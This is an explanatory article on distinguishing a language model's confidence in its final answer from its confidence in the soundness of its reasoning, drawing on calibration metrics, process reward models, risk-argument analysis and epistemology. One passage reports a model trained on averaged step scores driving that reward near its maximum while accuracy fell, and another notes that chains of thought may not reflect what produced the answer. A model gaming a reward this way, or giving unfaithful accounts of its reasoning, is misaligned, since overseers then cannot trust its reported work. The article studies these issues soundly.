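# Separating a Model's Confidence in Its Reasoning from Its Confidence in Its Conclusion

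## What is the difference between trusting an answer and trusting the reasoning behind it?

A language model solving a problem usually writes out some reasoning and then an answer. The answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. A reader deciding how far to trust the model therefore has to estimate both how likely the answer is to be right and how likely the reasoning is to be sound.

A wrong method can produce a correct answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct because dividing the top and bottom by 16 also gives 1/4. But crossing out a digit is not division, and the 6 means six ones in 16 but six tens in 64. The same method reduces 16/65 to 1/5, which is wrong.

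*Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a fraction has digits a and b on top and b and c below, striking out the shared b leaves its value unchanged only when (10a + b)c = a(10b + c). For 16/64 both sides equal 64, but for 16/65 they equal 80 and 65. Someone who strikes out digits never checks this condition, and it rarely holds. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists exactly four proper fractions with two digits above and below for which the method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions with their digits arranged this way and no zeros, so the method works for about one in ninety.

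People easily miss an error in reasoning when the answer is right. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who once "cancelled" the sixes in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4, in front of a class of engineering students. Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half.

Answer confidence, c, is the probability someone gives to the answer being correct, and reasoning confidence, v, is the probability they give to the reasoning being sound. An alert student in Shapira's class should have put c near 1, because 4 × 16 = 64 confirms the answer, but v near 0.

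Sound or flawed reasoning can go with a right or a wrong answer, which makes four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and answer 1/4. | Divide the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16, get 1/4, then write 1/5 on the answer line. |
| **Flawed reasoning** | Strike out the sixes in 16/64 and answer 1/4. | Strike out the sixes in 16/65 and answer 1/5. |

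A solution with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning is a false positive, because it passes any check of the answer alone. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, a benchmark for programs that check solutions in mathematics and engineering, call it a "lucky guess". In one of their examples, a model asked for the area of a circle of radius 2 uses the circumference formula, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also the area. The chance success rate, g, is the probability that the answer is right when the reasoning is flawed. It is 1/90 for digit-striking on the 360 fractions above and 1/2 for a coin flip on a yes-or-no question.

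A model can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer if its last line does not match its own working. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes this mismatch among its categories of reasoning flaws, with the example of a model that argues for option D and then answers A. Sound reasoning can also appear to end in a wrong answer when the answer key contains an error, because the grader then marks a correct solution wrong.

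False positives and these slips are both discordant cases, in which the reasoning and the answer differ in quality, so judging one is not enough to judge the other. Most of what follows depends on these cases, because when the reasoning and the answer are both good or both bad, a judge who looks only at the answer will also be right about the reasoning.

### Valid steps and sound reasoning

Reasoning can also fail without an invalid step like striking out the sixes. Suppose a pupil misreads 16/64 as 15/60, divides top and bottom by 15, and answers 1/4. Each step follows from the one before, but the pupil started from a fraction that was not in the question.

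Logicians distinguish faults in an argument's form from faults in its premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. In one of its examples, every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel in time, so every toaster can travel in time. That argument is valid but unsound. An argument can also be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true, as in the argument that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives there, so he must be a pope. The same form would prove that the Earth is a basketball, because basketballs are round and so is the Earth.

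The distinction also applies to single steps. A step is a valid inference if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Sound reasoning starts from true premises and makes only valid inferences. Both pupils reached 1/4 through unsound reasoning. The one who misread the fraction made valid inferences from a false premise, and the one who struck out the sixes made an invalid inference from a true premise.

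A sound deductive argument always ends in a true conclusion, so the case in the top right cell of the table can occur only if there is a slip after the reasoning has finished. This guarantee also limits how far v can exceed c. It holds in mathematics and formal logic, where most of the evidence on models comes from. But a doctor can reason without error from a patient's symptoms and still reach the wrong diagnosis, so a claim about "sound reasoning" in a mathematics experiment does not transfer directly to medicine.

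AI researchers mostly ignore the logicians' usage and call both properties "validity". Lee and Hockenmaier, in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), call the field's terms highly unstandardised. They find that "validity" means entailment (the step follows from earlier ones) in work on factual and commonsense questions, but correctness in work on mathematics and logic. In *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues describe validity as whether the model's text is "a sound line of reasoning". Wang and colleagues mark a solution as valid only if its reasoning is "logically sound" and correctly derives the answer.

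This looseness can change what an experiment measures. Lee and Hockenmaier treat groundedness, whether a step is true to the question, as a separate category. If the question states that Einstein died in 1955 and the model writes 1965, the step is ungrounded. If the question gives only his birth in 1879 and his age at death, 76, and the model writes 1965, the step is invalid. A checker that tests only whether steps follow from one another would catch the second mistake but could miss the first.

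### How a model writes reasoning and an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The chain of thought is the text the model generates this way before its answer. Nwadike and colleagues explain that it helps because one pass through the network can do only a limited amount of computation, while a model that writes down partial results can build on them for as many steps as the problem needs.

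This procedure does not force the answer to follow from the chain of thought. The model computes the answer's tokens from all the preceding text, including the question, so it may produce the answer from the question alone, even after a derivation that does not support it. Lee and Hockenmaier list this pattern as shortcut reasoning.

The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on. Faithfulness is different from soundness, since a model can faithfully write out a bad method or write a correct proof of something it had already guessed. Soundness is a property of the text, so a reader can check it without knowing what went on inside the model.

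Developers often have a second model, called a reward model, do that checking. It scores a language model's output, and developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or to decide what further training should reinforce. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, usually for whether its final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the 16/64 example, where a checker that looks only at the outcome passes the solution, but one that follows the process rejects it at the cancelling step. Whether a PRM catches such an error depends on its training labels. Some labels come from people who judge each step. Others, called Monte Carlo labels, are the share of sampled continuations from a step that reach the correct answer.

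### Getting a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to learn a model's confidence is to ask for it. The level the model states, in words or numbers, is called verbalised confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) asks the model for its "best guess" and for a probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is right. Models that reason at length usually give a chain of thought, then the answer, then the number. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give two versions of c, one before the reasoning and one after it. The first estimates how often the model would solve the problem over many attempts, and the second estimates how likely this particular answer is to be right.

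The wording of a prompt can hide the difference between confidence in an answer and confidence in the reasoning behind it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to analyse its confidence "about the solution", which could include the reasoning. But the prompt then defines a score of 0 as meaning that the answer is likely incorrect.

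Researchers compute token-probability confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens it writes, without asking the model how confident it is. Suppose the answer 1/4 takes three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.648. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is the cube root of 0.648, or about 0.87.

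Applying the same calculation to the tokens of each reasoning step does not give a reliable value for v. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) points out that a model can write a logically flawed step with high probability and a correct but novel step with low probability. For example, striking out a common digit may get high probability because it looks much like cancelling a common factor, which is a common step.

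### Scoring a confidence

Suppose a model answers ten problems. On five, it gives a confidence of 0.9, and four of those answers are right. On the other five, it gives 0.6, and two are right.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This model gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and half at 0.6. It is overconfident, because only 80% of the first group and 40% of the second are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average mismatch. It groups answers by confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the answers. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15.

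The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 0.6, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The average for the ten answers is 0.225.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUROC is 17 out of 24, or 0.71, compared with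 0.5 for a coin flip.

These measures can disagree. A model that stated 0.6 for all ten answers would match its overall accuracy and have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for picking out the wrong answers, a problem Finlay and colleagues warn about. This model's AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that AUROC has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the ranking, so a model that inflated every confidence by the same amount would keep its score.

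Now let a mathematician read the ten solutions. Two of the four right answers at 0.9 turn out to come from tricks like digit-striking. The two right answers at 0.6 have proper derivations, and all four wrong answers rest on errors. Each confidence level then has two sound solutions out of five. Scoring the same stated numbers as if they were reasoning confidences gives the last row of this table:

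| Confidence | Scored against | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as stated | Right answer | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 every time | Right answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.6, as stated | Sound reasoning | 0.35 | 0.385 | 0.50 |

The stated confidences carry some information about the answers and none about the reasoning. Two false positives in ten were enough to produce this difference. Without them, the first and last rows would have been identical, and nobody could have told from these scores whether the model was reporting c or v. An experiment on reasoning confidence therefore needs enough discordant cases to tell the two apart.

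Even for answers, the scores depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of mostly factual questions. They kept each answer and its verbalised confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. This raised the average AUROC of the token scores from 0.57 to 0.76. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it looked like the better signal under the first set-up and the worse one under the second.

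### When one number is enough

Someone who needs a quarter of a cup of flour does not care how the model simplified 16/64, so they need only c, the model's confidence in its answer. Arguably, c is enough for nearly everyone, because a confidence given after the chain of thought can already take the quality of the reasoning into account, and a bad derivation should lower it.

Doubt about the reasoning should sometimes lower confidence in the answer. But the student who checks that 4 × 16 = 64 can be sure of the answer and equally sure that the method is bad. Lowering c to signal the bad method would make it a worse estimate of whether the answer is right, and leaving it high would hide the problem, so one number can't convey both. Reporting the probability that both the answer and the reasoning are right would not help much either, because a reader who saw a low figure wouldn't know whether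 to reject the answer or only the working.

The difference matters to anyone who will use the reasoning again. A user who learns from a model to simplify fractions by striking out shared digits will get 16/65 wrong. A teacher has to mark the method, and a mathematician who extends a proof builds on its intermediate steps, so a false lemma does damage even if the final theorem is true. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar point about debugging, education and agents that use tools, where one incorrect step can spoil what comes after it even if the answer was correct.

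Current practice is some way from providing a separate measure of confidence in a model's reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results, even for answers, in the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3. They add that measuring calibration only on the final answer misses mistakes in the reasoning. Research on training models to express uncertainty has also focused mostly on the final answer, according to *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026).

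Whether models could supply that number depends on three questions. The first is whether they represent the difference, meaning that something in their internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text) tracks the soundness of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer. Researchers look for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off those activations. The second is whether models can report the difference, so that asking for v gets more than a restatement of c. A model might well have the information and fail to put it into words. The third is whether training can teach models to judge the two separately where they fall short.

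## How are the two probabilities related?

A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the reasoning is sound and leads to it, or the reasoning is flawed and the answer is right anyway. Adding the probabilities of these two routes gives the answer confidence:

c = v·t + (1 − v)·g

Here t is the probability of a right answer given sound reasoning, and g is the probability of getting the right answer by chance. t is 1 for deduction, ignoring errors in copying out the answer, and lower for a doctor's diagnosis.

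If a deductive problem has v = 0.6 and asks a yes-or-no question, where flawed reasoning is right half the time, then c = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the answer is instead a number that flawed reasoning reaches only once in a hundred attempts, then c = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604. The reasoning is equally trustworthy in both cases, and c differs by almost 0.2 only because the yes-or-no answer is easier to get right by luck.

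When t is 1, as in a deductive problem, c can't be lower than v, so v = 0.9 and c = 0.7 would be inconsistent. The doctor can consistently report those same values, because v = 0.9, t = 0.75 and g = 0.25 give c = 0.7.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same equation for language models. They assume that t is greater than g, arguing that models pick up strong logical habits from their training text, but they accept that this can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers. A formal definition in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) implies the much stronger claim that any solution with an incorrect step has a wrong answer, which amounts to setting g to 0. This rules out false positives, and striking out the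 sixes in 16/64 counts as a correct step because it leads to 1/4.

### Working back from the answer to the reasoning

Rearranging the equation gives reasoning confidence in terms of answer confidence:

v = (c − g)/(t − g)

So c alone does not fix v. For a deductive problem with c = 0.8, v could be anything from 0 to 0.8:

| Chance success rate, g | Reasoning confidence, v |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
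| 0.01 | 0.798 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

The calculation also becomes more sensitive to small changes in c as g approaches t. If t is 1 and g is 0.9, a c of 0.95 implies a v of 0.5, while a c of 0.96 implies 0.6. When t and g are equal, c is the same whatever v is, and the formula divides by zero. This could happen with a famous problem whose answer the model has memorised and will write down regardless of its derivation.

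The correct value of g depends on what the judge already knows. For a fraction drawn at random from the 360 in the earlier example, digit-striking has a g of 1/90. But for the student who has checked that 4 × 16 = 64, g and t are both 1, because 1/4 is right whichever method produced it. Any direct check of the answer has this effect, so a high c that comes from such a check is not evidence about the method. The value of g also depends on how strictly the judge defines a flaw. For example, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes 24 model solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error somewhere. Only two of them failed to support the answer.

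### What a right answer reveals about the reasoning

Suppose someone checks the model's answer and finds that it is right. By Bayes' rule, the new reasoning confidence is v·t/c, the share of right answers that come from sound reasoning. When t = 1, this is v/c. On the yes-or-no question, reasoning confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. On the question with g = 0.01, it rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.604, or about 0.993.

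A v of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 that the reasoning is sound. The two cases differ so much because a right answer multiplies those odds by t/g, which is 2 on the yes-or-no question and 100 on the other. A right answer is therefore strong evidence of good reasoning only when flawed reasoning seldom produces it. A wrong answer to a deductive problem brings v down to 0 in either case, because t = 1.

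This also matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method in which a program rewards the model when its final answer is right. Sound solutions earn an average reward of t, flawed ones earn g, and the overall average is c. In the example, sound solutions earn 0.2 more than average when g = 0.5 and 0.396 more when g = 0.01. Wen and colleagues prove that, as long as t exceeds g, this advantage makes training favour correct reasoning on average, even though nobody checks the reasoning. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still earns as much as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, it learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a second model used to judge the reasoning still found flaws in a substantial share of the responses.

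### Long chains of steps

For a solution with many steps, v is the probability that every step is right. If each of 50 steps has a 0.99 chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, then v is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 0.605. This makes the model barely more trustworthy than the solver in the example above. Over 100 steps, v drops to 0.37. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the step probabilities in this way to score a whole solution.

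Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a programming tutorial from an AI research organisation, tries the method on a problem about cookies. Beth bakes 4 × 2 dozen cookies and 16 people share them, so each person gets 6. A model gives the four reasoning steps, all of them correct, probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to about 0.18. When the model judges the answer and the steps together, it still puts the chance that 6 is right below 50%, according to Ought's *Checking answers*.

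The tutorial asks how anyone could be confident of an answer if every extra step lowers the product. High confidence is possible partly because 0.18 estimates v, which is only a lower limit on c. Someone who multiplies 6 by 16 and gets 96 can be sure of the answer without trusting the four steps. It is also possible because a better checker would give correct steps higher scores.

Ought prompts the model to assume that the previous steps are correct. The resulting probabilities can be multiplied without any further assumption, because the chance that steps 1 and 2 are both right equals the chance that step 1 is right times the chance that step 2 is right given step 1. If each score is instead a step's overall chance of being right, multiplying the scores assumes that errors are independent. Two steps that are each right 90% of the time are both right 81% of the time if their errors are independent,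 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never fail together. For 50 steps that are each right 99% of the time, v could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.99.

When errors cluster in the same solutions, v is higher than the product, because more of the other solutions are free of errors. Suppose a model never makes a mistake on half its problems and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 50 steps without a mistake with probability 0.68, up from 0.605. Some clustering seems likely in practice. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's final answer was likely to be wrong when the answer it would have given after only its first step was wrong.

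All of this assumes that one bad step makes the whole solution wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a model corrects an earlier mistake. A product of step probabilities that still includes the abandoned step will be too low.

### Multiplying step scores or taking the lowest

Developers who use a process reward model to choose among solutions have to combine its step scores into one number. Besides multiplying them, they often take the lowest. If each score is the step's overall chance of being right, the minimum is an upper limit on v, since a chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step. It equals v only if the other steps never fail when the weakest one succeeds. For the 50-step chain, the minimum is 0.99, while the product is 0.605.

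The choice between the product and the minimum of the step probabilities has mattered less for picking the best solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each mathematics problem. The chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. A small change in how the researchers counted neutral steps reversed the order. The paper notes that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

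That bias can give a solution a higher score for omitting a step. Five steps scored at 0.9 each have a product of 0.59. Deleting one raises the product to 0.66 if the other scores stay the same, even if the argument now has a gap. The geometric mean stays at 0.9. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this by deleting a step from one of 32 solutions, rescoring it and checking whether the reward model's choice changed. In all 14 pairings of a reward model with a set of problems, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

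Such differences hardly affect answer accuracy. With one reward model from the Qwen family, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean each picked a right answer on 447 of 500 grade-school problems. But they picked different solutions on 121 of the problems, and on 107 of those both answers were right. Counting right answers therefore doesn't show which rule chose the better reasoning.

An ordinary average is riskier, because a model can raise it by surrounding a bad step with safe ones. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a model on medical questions using step scores as the reward. When the reward was the average score, it climbed close to its maximum while accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy improved when the reward was the lowest step score instead.

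Neither the product nor the minimum makes sense for scores from models trained on Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. If that chance is 80% at each of three successive steps, it is still 80% at the end, and multiplying the scores to get 51% counts the same doubt three times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the last step's score worked best for these models and recommends using it, while the product and the minimum did better for models trained on people's judgements of each step. The last score is in effect an estimate of c. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) had also found it best with Monte Carlo labels, and remarked that using it in effect turns a process reward model into an outcome reward model.

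### More than one argument for the same answer

A chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, but a second argument can still establish the same answer. If two deductive arguments are independent and each is sound with probability 0.6, both are flawed with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. At least one is sound with probability 0.84, so c is at least 0.84, well above the 0.6 for each argument alone. The probability that both are sound is only 0.36. Adding a second proof to a solution can therefore raise c while lowering the chance that every step is correct.

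Correlated errors make a chain of steps more likely to be sound, but they make it less likely that at least one of two arguments is sound. Suppose both arguments rely on a lemma that has a 0.8 chance of being true, and if it is true, each is independently sound with probability 0.75. Each argument still has an overall chance of 0.6, but the chance that at least one is sound drops from 0.84 to 0.75. Even proofs with nothing visible in common are rarely completely independent, because both must contain a flaw if the conclusion is false. Two solutions from the same language model may well share a misreading of the question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 0.84 suggests.

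### When a risk estimate rests on a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same equation to expert reports on catastrophic risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A)

P(A) is the reasoning confidence. P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound, replaces t, and P(X | not A), the probability of X if it is flawed, replaces g. Experts who calculate a risk of one in a billion have estimated only P(X | A), because their calculation can't include the chance that it is mistaken.

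Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues think that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examine a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to calculate that the collider's chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error,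 the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived similar natural collisions. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be left to observe a planet that had not survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. If that is right, the original report was a false positive, because its argument for the collider's safety was faulty even though the collider was safe.

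The 0.3% is the chance that the argument fails. Calculating the risk also requires P(X | ¬A), which is much harder to estimate because one can't tell from an argument's failure what is true instead. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues assume a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | ¬A) would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They say that few people would claim to have much idea of its value, and that nobody should assume it is that low without an argument.

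In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Scott Alexander proposes setting the missing number to whatever probability one held before hearing the argument. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, and there is no other information, the chance returns to 50%. An argument someone trusts only 99% can therefore reduce their estimate of a risk by at most a factor of about a hundred. Under this rule, a lottery ticket can keep its one in a billion chance, because the possibility of being wrong about how the lottery works gives no reason to favour one player over another.

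For an unprecedented catastrophe, though, the starting figure may be as uncertain as the argument. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of how researchers put numbers on threats to humanity, describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. The estimates came from the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

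In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a mistake could just as easily have made the original figure too high, but they reply that when the figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the one in a billion should stand, a 10% chance that the probability is one in a million would bring the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

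They add that the correction matters little for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds when the argument is 99.9% likely to be sound. With a v of 0.6, as in the example at the start, the second term can change c a great deal, whether c is high or low. The probability g is easier to estimate for a language model than for a collider. A researcher can collect a thousand flawed solutions to problems with known answers and count how many got the answer right, but nobody can collect a thousand failed safety arguments and count the disasters that followed.

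## What does epistemology say about being right for bad reasons?

The equation that links c and v rests on the assumption that someone can tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, is largely about what separates the two. Most epistemologists agree that a true belief isn't always knowledge, but they disagree about how a person must have come to hold the belief for it to count as knowledge.

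### Having good reasons and using them

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors at Mansour's trial. Both have followed the evidence closely, and it gives them good reason to think he is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious.

Both jurors have propositional justification for believing that Mansour is guilty, which means that they have good reasons to believe it. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, because only she believes it for those reasons. Knowledge requires doxastic justification, so she knows that Mansour is guilty and Miss Not doesn't. Miss Not could later recite the evidence to a reporter as well as anyone, and it would be a good argument, but it wouldn't be why she convicted him.

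Turri argues that a belief can lack doxastic justification even when someone has good reasons for it and bases it on them, because people can use the right reasons in the wrong way. Many epistemologists have thought that meeting those two conditions is enough. In Turri's example, Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons. From these two facts alone, both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Lacy uses a rule that allows any conclusion from any two premises. Following that rule could never give him a justified belief, even though his premises are true and his conclusion follows from them.

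If the two men wrote out their arguments, the texts could be identical, and both would be sound. Lacy's bad rule would show only on other problems, where he might conclude from two equally good premises that the Spurs will lose. So someone who reasons terribly can still get a high v for one written solution. This is a drawback of treating soundness as a property of the text, though it doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to reuse the argument.

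Turri compares reasoning to carpentry. Good lumber and tools don't guarantee a good deck, because the carpenter still has to build it properly. He proposes explaining propositional justification in terms of doxastic justification, reversing the usual order. On his view, a person has good reason to believe something because they have some way of coming to believe it that would make the belief doxastically justified.

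### What it takes to believe something for a reason

Miss Not does not base her belief on the evidence. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation, which is hard to define.

The most common accounts of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason are causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. They hold that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes or sustains it in the right way. "In the right way" is needed because of cases like one from Alvin Plantinga. Suppose you see Sylvia, get rattled, spill tea on your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. Your belief that you saw Sylvia helped cause your belief that your leg hurts, but is no evidence for it.

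Kevin McCain proposes counting only direct causes, which rules out Sylvia because the pain comes in between. But this has an odd result for long arguments. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t is not based on p. McCain replies that her belief in t still depends on p. On this account, the answer to a 50-step derivation would be based only on the premises of the last inference.

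Doxastic accounts hold that a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks the reason is a good one for it. This avoids the problem with Sylvia, since nobody thinks that seeing her is evidence of a sore leg. However, small children seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence. And thinking that a reason is good doesn't always make a belief rest on it. Suppose a cult leader convinces a follower, Ezekiel, that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel's belief about what he had for breakfast still doesn't rest on his belief in God.

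The two camps disagree about Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads in the cards that the client is innocent of the eighth and believes it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does. But the murders are so horrible, and he wants so much to believe the killer has been caught, that the argument alone could not have changed his mind. He remains convinced only because of his faith in the cards.

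Lehrer thinks that the lawyer's argument gives him knowledge, which fits a doxastic account. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, finds this unconvincing because it seems wrong to call the lawyer's belief justified if the cards alone determine it. Keith Korcz's mixed account accepts either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason, but this makes basing look like two different things.

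The accounts also suggest different ways to find out why someone believes something. On a doxastic account, it makes sense to ask them. On a causal account, their answer may be wrong, and a better test is to take the reason away and see whether they still hold the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account that uses a similar test as a definition, so that a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason.

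### Good reasoning that is right by luck

Someone can use good reasons properly and still be right only by luck. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed this in a paper of three pages. Philosophers had proposed that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. One of his two counterexamples runs as follows:

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
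2. Smith concludes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
4. In fact Smith himself will get the job. He also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.

Smith's final belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. It is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

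Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in step 2. He also assumes that someone who deduces a conclusion from a justified belief, and accepts it for that reason, is justified in believing the conclusion. Both assumptions are hard to give up. Without the first, hardly anyone would be justified in believing what a company president told them.

Unlike the student who used a bad method by striking out the sixes in 16/64, Smith did nothing wrong. His argument is unsound because it relies on a false belief about Jones, but each step was reasonable given what he knew. A careful judge with the same evidence would have given his reasoning a high v. That v could even be well calibrated, since company presidents are usually right about whom they will hire. In the equation for c, Smith's success belongs to the second term, where the answer is right although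 the reasoning is unsound.

One response is to require that a belief track the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Robert Nozick requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Smith fails this test because he would have held his belief even with nine coins in his own pocket, which would have made it false. But the test is not much use in mathematics, where a true belief, such as that 16/64 equals 1/4, could not have been false.

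### Judging a belief by the process behind it

Goldman makes a related point with the example of Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of hopelessly confused reasoning. A mathematical truth can't be false, so in a sense Nelson's belief is guaranteed to be right, yet it is plainly unjustified. Goldman concludes that justification depends on what caused the belief. He observes that bad causes, such as confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, tend to produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones.

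Goldman's theory, process reliabilism, says that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Reasoning needs a slightly different condition, because even perfect reasoning can produce falsehoods from false premises. It has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are, and the premises themselves have to be justified. Smith's deduction meets both conditions, so Goldman can agree with Gettier that Smith was justified.

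The theory doesn't require people to know that their beliefs are justified, or to be able to defend them. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a fact can still be justified in believing it, if they learned it in a reliable way and their memory has preserved it.

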